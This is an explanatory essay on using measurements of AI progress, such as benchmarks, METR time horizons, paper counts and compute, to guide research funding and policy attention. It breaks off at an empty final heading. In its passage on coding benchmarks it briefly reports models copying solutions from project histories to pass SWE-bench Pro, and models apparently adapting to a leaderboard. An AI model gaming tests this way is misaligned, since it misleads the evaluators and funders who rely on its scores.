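# Using measurements of AI progress to decide where research money and policy attention go

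## How AI progress is measured, and what a funder decides

Suppose a research council, a public body that awards government science grants, has £50 million to spend on artificial intelligence over the next five years. It has good applications in cyber security, mathematics, robotics and medicine, but cannot fund them all. Each of these is an AI domain, meaning a kind of task or field of use in which evaluators measure AI ability separately. AI systems have improved much faster in some domains than in others. Several organisations now practise progress monitoring, which means repeating the same measurements over time to track change. In 2021, researchers urged governments to do this too and to use the results to guide research funding. How far the results can guide the council depends on what the evaluators measured and which decision the council has to make.

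### What the measures count

Most published figures on AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every system faces the same tasks, a reader can compare two systems, or this year's systems with last year's. OSWorld tests AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) on real computer work. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts the agents' success rate at 66.3%, up from roughly 12% and within six percentage points of human performance.

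Benchmarks cover only tasks that can be written down and marked in a repeatable way, which leaves out more in some domains than in others. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a benchmark run in software simulation, but at only 12% of household tasks in real homes. A council that saw only the simulated score would think robotics was nearly finished. Physical tests are hard to standardise because homes are unpredictable, robots differ in their hardware, and there are many acceptable ways to do a task such as folding a shirt.

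Percentages on different benchmarks also have no common unit. Leading models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. That gain can't be compared with 30 points on OSWorld, because the value of a point depends on how each test's designers mixed easy and hard tasks. The AI Index restates scores as a percentage of the human score, but these figures are easily confused with ordinary scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the Index puts AI close to 100% in 2025, whereas OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best result in February 2026 as 80.9%. These can both be right, since only OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks solved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a statistical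 method to combine many benchmarks into one scale. This helps show how fast AI as a whole is progressing, but it is much less useful for choosing between domains, because a single scale largely averages out their differences.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than one hundred tasks and times them. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours,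 it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The unit is attractive because people who have never seen a benchmark can understand an hour of expert work. But METR cautions that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. They are also self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less. Agents also do worse on messier work, which is what most jobs involve.

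Paper counts, or bibliometrics, show where researchers put their effort. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 118,000 papers on computer vision in 2024 and about 5,000 on robotics, with some papers included under more than one topic. Such counts cover fields that have no good benchmark, but they lag behind the research. The newest year in that report, published in April 2026, was 2024. Paper counts can also miss the places where AI capabilities are growing. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but only six of the hundred most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reported that workshop participants kept returning to the question of what counts as AI, because without an agreed answer it is hard to separate growth in AI research from growth in neighbouring fields.

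Investment figures measure inputs too. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts corporate AI investment in 2025 at $581.7 billion, up 130% in a year. These figures reflect what investors expect, but they miss some sources of money. Private investment in the United States was 23 times China's, but that comparison excludes the large sums Chinese state funds put into industry, including AI. The figures can also include spending on things other than AI. Raymond Perrault, one of the AI Index's creators, told Stanford HAI that AI is a fairly small share of the cost of building a self-driving car, so counting the whole investment as AI overstates the amount spent on AI.

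Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into developing and running AI, is easier to measure. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres because they give early, concrete signs of how fast the capacity to develop AI is expanding. But a compute count misses improvements in software. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* includes an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of around six each year, so a company could keep improving its models quickly without adding compute. Compute figures also provide little information about particular domains, since one general-purpose model may write code, answer legal questions and do mathematics.

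The last measure is use in the world, which is perhaps closest to what a ministry cares about. The figures depend heavily on the question asked. Stanford HAI finds that 88% of organisations use AI, but that the share deploying AI agents is in single digits for nearly every business function. Use also trails what AI can do, often by years, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool. Adoption surveys also miss use by criminals, which matters in a domain like cyber security.

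### Level, rate and misleading scores

A domain's level is how capable AI currently is in it, and its rate is how fast that capability is growing. Robots succeed at 12% of household tasks. Computer-using agents once scored about 12% on OSWorld and later reached 66.3%. A funder could not have predicted from the level alone whether either was about to improve.

Because growth compounds, a domain where AI is weaker but improving faster can overtake one where it is stronger within the life of a grant. In one imaginary domain, AI has a time horizon of 60 minutes, which doubles every 12 months. In another, the horizon is only 10 minutes but doubles every 4 months. After *t* months the horizons are 60 × 2^(*t*/12) and 10 × 2^(*t*/4) minutes. The second catches up with the first after about fifteen and a half months, and after three years the first is 8 hours and the second is roughly 85 hours. This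 makes the large assumption that both trends hold for three years.

A benchmark is saturated when systems score so near the maximum that it no longer shows differences between them. Leading systems now match or exceed people on ImageNet, an old image-recognition test, so flat scores on it don't show whether computer vision has stalled. Time horizons have a similar ceiling. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

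Contamination means that a model was trained on the test material, like a student who has seen the exam in advance. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people gain by improving it. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high rank on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Funders face a similar problem with applicants. According to Perrault's interview with Stanford HAI, people who want more government money may pick the numbers that make a country look as if it is underinvesting.

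Coding tests are an example of how badly these faults can mislead in combination. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI then audited 138 of the problems that one of its models often failed, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description, so that correct repairs could fail. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which also estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones, equal to roughly a tenth of the whole test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the firm Artificial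 Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' own histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A council could have concluded from the first test that progress in coding was slowing, and from the second that it was rapid.

Even audits of benchmarks need careful reading. The AI Index reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, but its chart labels this figure "Precision@50". That term normally means the share of the fifty most suspicious questions that proved faulty. If that is the meaning here, 42% is far too high an estimate for a whole test.

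### Who publishes the figures

The AI Index is the broadest of the public monitors. Its 2026 edition, the ninth, gathers data on benchmark results, papers, patents, investment, adoption, laws and public opinion, much of it from other organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, covers a narrower range. Its *Making sense of AI* lists databases of hardware, training compute, investment and data centres, alongside the group's own tests of new models. The group also publishes an index of models' overall ability. Its *Our latest work* records a November 2026 change to the index's statistical method, intended to improve estimates of uncertainty.

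METR publishes time horizons for publicly available models, though not for all of them. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available to test. Models that become unavailable will keep making it hard to build a long, consistent series.

Two of the monitors belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public account of the trends. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas the report covers, including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people. The institute now also publishes doubling times for the length of cyber tasks that models complete. The OECD,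 an intergovernmental organisation, rates AI for readers who cannot interpret benchmark scores. It uses nine scales, from language and social interaction to manipulation and robotic intelligence, each with five levels up to full human equivalence. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* states that experts use their own judgement where no good test exists. The first ratings date from November 2024. One set of ratings shows how capable AI is but not how fast it is improving, and the OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026.

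The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made an earlier attempt when it launched a public tracker of AI progress in June 2017. EFF wanted to know "what types of AI we need to start engaging with" in law, politics and technical safety. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) divided the field into problems, attached one or more metrics to each, and collected the scores that researchers had reported. It also included problems that had no metric yet. It listed writing programs from a description in ordinary language as "a very unsolved problem", and used results from a dataset of trading cards to measure it. The tracker was active only during 2017, so it recorded the level of program-writing just before the years when the rate of improvement would have been worth knowing. EFF now keeps the page as an archive, with a warning that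 it is out of date.

### What the council is deciding

The council could use the same chart for different purposes. It might fund research that advances a domain, or research that protects people against what AI can do in that domain. It might also advise ministers to give the domain policy attention, which is the limited time that ministers, officials and legislators have for any issue.

In cyber security, for example, AI agents solved 15% of the problems in a set of tasks in 2024 and 93% by the 2026 AI Index, according to Lynch. A funder could treat this as a reason to pay for more research to advance the domain, since the methods evidently work and grants should produce results soon, or as a reason not to, since the results will arrive anyway. The council cares about marginal value, the extra good that the next pound does, but a progress curve shows what everybody's money achieved together.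 It also matters how crowded the domain is, meaning how much money and talent others already put in. Private investment in AI came to $344.7 billion in 2025, so £50 million would be a tiny share of the money in any area that companies care about, though it might be most of the money in an area they neglect.

A fast trend is a more direct reason to fund protective research, but it also leaves less time to do it. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some domain when its time horizon reaches 16 hours, which is four doublings from its current one hour. If the time horizon doubles every 12 months, the council has four years, enough to set up a programme in one year and run it for three. If it doubles every 4 months, the council has only 16 months, and the same programme would end 32 months after the danger arrived. The council would then have more reason to fund quick measures, such as paying engineers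 to repair widely used software, than the long grants that research councils usually award.

Policy attention depends less on the rate of progress than on whether only a government can do what is needed. Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, by Stanford HAI's count, and they need traffic rules whether or not their test scores are still rising. In cyber security, ministers might have to warn hospitals and banks quickly even if the council puts no money into making AI better at hacking. AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. Google's AI went from a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to gold in 2025. The council may well want to pay for mathematicians to use the new tools, but a minister has little to decide, except perhaps where the mathematics affects codes and ciphers.

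## The 2021 proposal that governments fund research by progress data

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urged governments to monitor AI progress and included a rule for using the results to set research budgets. Whittlestone and Clark complained that AI applications such as facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) kept surprising governments. Officials got much of their information by convening experts, which was slow and unsystematic. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they already do with inflation. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Jack Clark worked at the AI company Anthropic and co-directed the AI Index, so he knew what data a government could obtain.

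### The rule

The paper describes its funding rule in only a few sentences. A government first counts the papers in each area of AI to measure how much attention researchers are giving it, then uses scores on the area's widely used benchmarks to measure how much progress they are making. An area with a lot of progress but comparatively little attention may be a good opportunity for more funding. If researchers publish a lot but the scores hardly improve, an obstacle is probably slowing them down, and the government should target money at it.

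| | Fast progress on benchmarks | Slow progress on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Few papers | Opportunity: extra money may go a long way | No advice |
| Many papers | No advice | Obstacle: target money at whatever is holding researchers back |

Whittlestone and Clark left two of the four cells empty. An area with many papers and fast progress presumably needs little help. An area with few papers and slow progress is harder to interpret, because its problems may be very hard or hardly anyone may have tried them. A funder would make opposite decisions in those two cases but can't tell from the data which one applies.

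In fields where nobody can measure progress well, such as robotics, the authors wanted governments to pay for better tests first. From 2015 to 2017 Amazon ran a yearly competition in which robots picked items off shelves and stowed them. Amazon then dropped the event, the authors believed, because progress had been slower than the company hoped. Robot trials are expensive and hard to standardise, and the hardware breaks. A public testing programme would give researchers a target and give officials data to track over time.

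The paper also has a defensive rule. If publishing and ability both surge in AI for cyber offence, meaning attacks on other people's software, a government might spend more on cyber defence. Because the money goes to the domain that counters the one with the surge, the decision depends on how far defence lags and whether money can close the gap in time, not on whether offence is crowded or whether grants would speed it up. The authors therefore wanted governments to compare the trends in offence and defence as well as follow each separately.

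Their passage on early warning is more about policy attention than about grants. They argued that the amount of compute used to develop a language model is directly related to how useful or harmful the model may become, so a government that knew who was using large amounts of compute would know early which companies were likely to release powerful systems. Compute matters for grants too. They thought that if the cost of some kind of experiment rises tenfold or a hundredfold, a government should make sure it can still fund some researchers to work at that scale.

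### Why the rule cannot rank domains

The rule gives the research council with £50 million a list of candidates but no way to rank them, because it can justify funding both fast and slow domains. One member could propose mathematics because AI is improving quickly there, and another could propose household robots because progress is slow. Both could cite Whittlestone and Clark if the paper counts were suitable.

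Benchmarks can also misclassify a domain. Mishra and colleagues, including Clark, had warned a year earlier that researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones, which makes long-term progress difficult to track. A domain may look like an obstacle only because its benchmark is saturated, or like an opportunity only because developers have learned to pass the test.

Even if the benchmarks were perfect, neither their scores nor paper counts would measure how much good further progress would do, or how much of that progress the council's money would cause.

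### Ranking by marginal value

The further criterion that the council needs is the marginal value of its money in each domain. Suppose that a domain has importance *w*, that others already spend *s* on it, and that the council adds *x*. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that the benefit from research in the domain is

*w* × ln(*s* + *x*).

This means that every doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. Going from £10 million to £20 million achieves as much as going from £100 million to £200 million. The value of the next pound is the slope of the curve,

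*w* / (*s* + *x*),

which falls as the domain becomes more crowded, whoever the money comes from.

The council should give each pound to the domain where this ratio is highest. Each grant slightly lowers the ratio in that domain, so if the budget is large enough to fund several domains, the ratio ends up equal across them. Total spending in each of those domains, including other funders' money, is then proportional to the domain's importance. The council gives nothing to a domain where others already spend more than its proportional share, since it can't take their money out.

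If the council has a budget of 100 and others spend 300 on domain A and 20 on domain B, total spending will be 420. If the domains are equally important, each should have 210. A already has more than that, so the council gives all 100 to B, which brings B to only 120. If A is three times as important as B, the ideal totals are 315 and 105, so the council gives 15 to A and 85 to B.

| Importance of A, relative to B | Ideal total for A | Ideal total for B | Council gives A | Council gives B |
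|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 315 | 105 | 15 | 85 |
| 10 | 382 | 38 | 82 | 18 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

Domain A gets no funding until it is two and a half times as important as B. This strong preference for uncrowded domains comes entirely from the assumption that returns diminish. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out that crowdedness counts against a problem only if returns diminish. If returns were linear, the latest researcher to join would achieve as much as the average one, and the council could ignore what others spend.

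MacAskill and his co-authors describe a closely related formula for comparing global problems. It multiplies the value of progress by the amount of progress that a given percentage increase in resources would bring, then divides by the resources already devoted to the problem. The council's *w* combines the value of progress with the productivity of research, but the council may find it easier to estimate these separately. Ministers and the public can have views on how much a cure or a safer power grid is worth, but specialists would need to estimate how readily research would produce it.

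### Where speed comes in

The formula has no term for the rate of progress, so that rate can affect the council's decision only by changing the importance of the domain, the productivity of research in it, the time left to act, or how much others will spend.

Progress in AI can make further research more or less important. If AI is rapidly getting better at hacking, research that might produce a working defence becomes more valuable. But if AI can already do nearly everything people want from it in some domain, further progress there may be worth little, however fast it has recently improved.

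Fast progress may also be a sign that research is productive, but only after allowing for how quickly spending has grown. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that if returns are logarithmic and spending grows exponentially, progress will be steady. In his medical example, if research spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months of healthy life.

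The same reasoning can distinguish between two domains with identical progress curves. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year in both, on a scale where the points are comparable, but spending doubles every year in the first domain and grows by 10% a year in the second. A given percentage increase in spending then yields about seven times as much progress in the second domain. Whittlestone and Clark had a similar aim with their opportunity cell, which also compares progress with effort. But they used both the number of papers and its growth as signs of attention. Growth in effort helps the council estimate productivity, while the size of the effort shows how crowded the domain is.

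The time left to act matters because late research may be useless, like the security programme in the earlier example that ended 32 months after the danger arrived. The council can allow for this by counting only the benefits that would come in time. If A and B are equally important but only a third of B's benefits would come in time, A is in effect three times as important. The council should then give 15 to A instead of nothing.

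Fast progress also attracts money, so *s* should be a forecast of what others will spend over the life of the grant. Last year's figure may be far too low. Suppose A really is three times as important as B, but others are about to raise their spending on B from 20 to 200. The ideal totals become 450 for A and 150 for B. Others will already spend more than that on B, so the council should give all 100 to A. If it used the old figure, it would give B 85, and much of what that money paid for would probably have happened soon anyway.

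### When returns are not logarithmic

Logarithmic returns are most plausible for an established field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt derives them by assuming that about as many problems cost £1 million to solve as cost £10 million or £100 million, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easy problems first, each new batch costs ten times as much as the last and brings roughly the same benefit. He finds a similar pattern in American drug approvals, which have followed a roughly straight line over time while spending grew exponentially, but he accepts that this may have other causes.

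Other evidence supports diminishing returns more strongly than it supports a specifically logarithmic relationship. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, looks at human life expectancy over 170 years and weather forecasting over 50 years, and argues that measurable results grow much more slowly than funding. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*.

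The council's split depends heavily on the exact curve. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square root in new ones. It is unclear how well a count of good researchers tracks progress. But if returns do follow a square root, total spending should be proportional to the square of importance. If A is three times as important as B, its total should be nine times as large, so the council gives 78 to A and 22 to B, compared with 15 and 85 under a logarithm. This difference is a real concern because many AI domains are young. Near the end of a field, returns may be lower than a logarithm predicts.

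A smooth curve is also wrong where one discovery is worth far more than any other, because most of the benefit arrives in a single jump. Returns sometimes increase with spending. If an experiment needs £40 million of compute, a grant of £20 million buys nothing, so the council has to compare whole projects instead of the benefit of each extra pound. The rising cost of compute that Whittlestone and Clark worried about makes such cases more likely.

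*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, raises a different objection. Other funders may know things that the council doesn't, in which case their heavy spending on A is some evidence that A is important or productive. In the extreme case where all the other funders are well informed and share the council's aims, they will already have moved their money until the next pound does equal good everywhere they spend, and the council can learn nothing from how crowded a field is. The post therefore recommends looking for causes that others neglect because they value different things. A research council can apply this to companies, which have good reason to skip research they can't sell, such as repairs to free software that everybody uses. A lack of company money there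 is little evidence about whether the work is worth doing.

The formula also treats domains as separate, although better computer vision helps robots too. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, studied such spillovers and concluded that a planner who values long-term growth should put more research money into sectors whose inventions feed many others. This argument is weaker for countries that receive a lot of knowledge from abroad, which may well include a middle-sized country whose researchers closely follow American and Chinese publications.

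### The 2021 data in hindsight

The data that Whittlestone and Clark quoted came from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), which counted 34,736 AI preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before peer review) in 2020. Robotics and machine learning had grown fastest since 2015, by about 11 and 10 times, and computer vision made up 31.7% of the total. Nothing in these figures indicated that language models would become the most conspicuous part of AI within two years, and a funder who followed the growth rates would have focused on robotics.

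Whittlestone and Clark's full rule does better, because it adds benchmarks.

| Field | Preprints in 2020 | Share of total | Benchmarks by early 2021 | Place in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (general methods) | 11,098 | 32.0% | None for the field as a whole | Unclear |
| Computer vision | 11,001 | 31.7% | Flattening on some of the largest | Obstacle |
| Language | 5,573 | 16.0% | Systems overtaking human baselines | Opportunity |
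| Robotics | 2,571 | 7.4% | Few comparable tests | Unclear |

There were half as many papers on language as on vision, and systems were quickly passing human scores on language benchmarks. Researchers launched SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in May 2019 because systems had become too good at its predecessor. By January 2021 the leading system scored 90.3, against 89.8 for people. On SQuAD, a reading test, systems took 25 months to pass the human score on the original version and 10 months on a harder one. The AI Index concluded that language technology was improving faster than the tests used to measure it.

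For vision, the rule would have raised a false alarm, because many papers and flat scores can also mean that a test is nearly saturated, as ImageNet was. The best system already had the right label among its top five guesses 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for a rough human baseline. Whittlestone and Clark partly addressed this by proposing to follow harder variants of ImageNet alongside the original, such as one of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

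The ambiguity about attention makes robotics hard to classify. It had few papers, which with slow progress would put it in an empty cell, but the number was growing faster than in any other field, which suggests the obstacle cell. The growth comparison also depends on the period. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of papers grew by 35.8% in robotics and 35.4% in language, so a funder who looked only at the latest year would have seen almost no difference.

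A careful funder could therefore have picked out language in 2021, though probably as one candidate among several. The AI Index also drew attention that year to image generation and to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so the right row of the table was harder to choose then than it is now.

It would have been much harder to foresee that a single language model would become useful in so many domains at once, though there were signs. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor and could do tasks it had not been specifically trained for, after seeing a few examples or none. Its average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with the size of the model. But the AI Index warned that GPT-3 had so many possible uses that its effects were difficult to forecast, and that some of the new abilities developers were finding would be hard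 even to define. A system like this doesn't fit in a table with one row per field. Whittlestone and Clark's advice to track compute would have been more useful, since it would have identified the few companies building ever larger language models. The State of AI Report (2021), an annual review of the field, described these models as in a "scale-out phase", with each country wanting its own.

A funder who foresaw all this would still have had to ask how much good additional money would do. GPT-3 was so expensive to train that only a few organisations could afford to build such models, and a paper count leaves out what they spent. Language research was therefore more crowded than its 16% share of preprints suggests, at least for anyone who wanted to build large models. A modest public grant might have done more good elsewhere in the same field, for example in work on controlling what models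 write. The AI Index reported that GPT-3 could produce racist and inaccurate text, and that methods for controlling such output were still at an early stage.

### What governments have adopted

Whittlestone and Clark expected that their proposal could fail even if a government paid for it. They thought a government could easily set up a measurement body that had poor connections to the rest of government and whose figures didn't fit any decision officials had to make. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each with a clear policy need and a known user inside government. One suggested pilot would use paper counts and technical results to find where a country was falling behind and set priorities for public investment. They wanted governments to own the core data and set the objectives, even if universities or companies did some of the work.

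Adoption was slow at first. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking, in *Keeping an eye on AI*, which gaps in monitoring the British government was well placed to fill. Clark (2023), in *Information Markets and AI Development*, again argued for more measurement, coordinated with regulators' needs. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* described a more specific plan, a voluntary pilot in which leading laboratories would report the abilities and compute requirements of their most powerful new models to a British government office. The office would then suggest actions to other parts of government, which is meant to prevent the kind of isolation that Whittlestone and Clark feared.

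Since the 2021 proposal, governments have made the most progress in testing what AI can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models. In June 2025 the OECD published its first ratings of AI ability, which describe AI as of November 2024. In 2023 several leading developers made a voluntary promise to the US government to report their systems' capabilities and limitations.

Governments appear to have done less about another part of the proposal, monitoring where organisations use AI. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, most governments don't know whether bodies such as courts and utility companies are using it. Such a government could have excellent data on AI ability and still not know which public services depend on AI.

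Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not act, companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. Companies were already funding some measurement. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues listed Google and OpenAI among the AI Index's sponsors, although this doesn't show that the sponsors influenced its figures.

The funding rule seems to have had the least effect. To apply it, a government would have to measure research effort as well as collect test results, compare the two, and give the result to someone who controls a budget. Britain has come closer to following the defensive rule, with public tests of AI hacking skill and new spending in October 2026, but the tests may not have caused the spending.

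## METR and OECD comparisons of speed across domains

Whittlestone and Clark's rule assumes that a government can tell which domains are advancing fast. Nobody can yet do this reliably for more than a few domains. METR's 2025 comparison shows that AI was improving several times faster at contest mathematics than at driving a Tesla, but it isn't good enough to rank the fast domains against each other. The OECD's ratings cover a wider range of human abilities but don't include rates of improvement.

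### How METR calculates a time horizon

Unlike benchmark percentages, METR's time horizon provides a common unit for comparing domains. When METR times professionals on a task, it gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. Where it has no reliable timing, it relies mainly on an expert's estimate.

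The curve that METR fits to each agent's results is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the logarithm is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the curve gives these chances:

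| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Finally, METR takes the models that set a new record, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line to find the trend. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

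### The July 2025 comparison

All of those tasks came from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method by reusing published scores from nine existing benchmarks. Many of these had only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. For these, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and worked backwards to the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

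The human times were a bigger problem, because most of the benchmarks' designers had never timed anyone properly.

| Domain | Source of the human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Timed professionals, for most tasks | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | A three-hour exam, divided among its 15 questions | About 3 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | A rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty | 2 to 6 months |
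| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Average of two experts' time ratings | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (OSWorld) | Length of recorded demonstrations | Similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla) | Distance between drivers' interventions, converted to time | About 20 months |

The rule of thumb for programming came from one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, who remembered how long such problems took him while preparing for job interviews. For another mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right.

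Even so, the results for software, mathematics and science questions were fairly consistent. In all three, AI had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, probably a few minutes at most, but were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Some of that gap may have come from clumsy tools. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the agent had planned the steps correctly. The steep rise in OSWorld scores since then is at least consistent with METR's finding.

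Driving was the exception, at about 0.6 doublings a year. This figure gives funders only weak evidence that AI progresses slowly on physical tasks. It covers only Tesla's system, and the data came from a website that combines surveys with tracking apps. Drivers may also have switched the system on only where they trusted it. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not include it, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Driving was also the only domain in which METR used results from ordinary use instead of a test, so progress may look slow because driving is hard for AI, or because progress in ordinary use is slower than progress on tests in every domain.

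METR also tried video understanding, but its method did not work there. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a time horizon that would put video far ahead of software. METR left video out of the main comparison because a question about a long video may be no harder than one about a short clip. It excluded a benchmark if *β* was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time is then too weak a guide to difficulty.

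METR warned readers to treat any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy. Some horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, and some leaderboards lack the best models. The choice of benchmarks may also favour fast domains, since researchers tend to build tests where they expect progress soon. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but this is weaker evidence about other domains because METR could not sample domains at random.

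### What changed in 2026

When METR enlarged its own task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models themselves had not changed. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributed only a small part of the difference to that. If a reasonable change of tasks within one domain can shorten the doubling time by a fifth, then a gap of that size between two domains, each with its own tasks, may reflect only the choice of tasks. The gap between contest mathematics and Tesla's driving was much larger, roughly sevenfold.

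Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in each timing. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. This is expected, because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

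A more immediate problem was that models had begun to outgrow the tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The long tasks also had the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

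On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks, though most of their human times are again estimates. So the exponential trend in software and AI research has continued. METR has published no comparable new rates for driving or computer use, so funders comparing those domains with software still have to rely on the July 2025 figures.

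### How the success rate and the scale change the order

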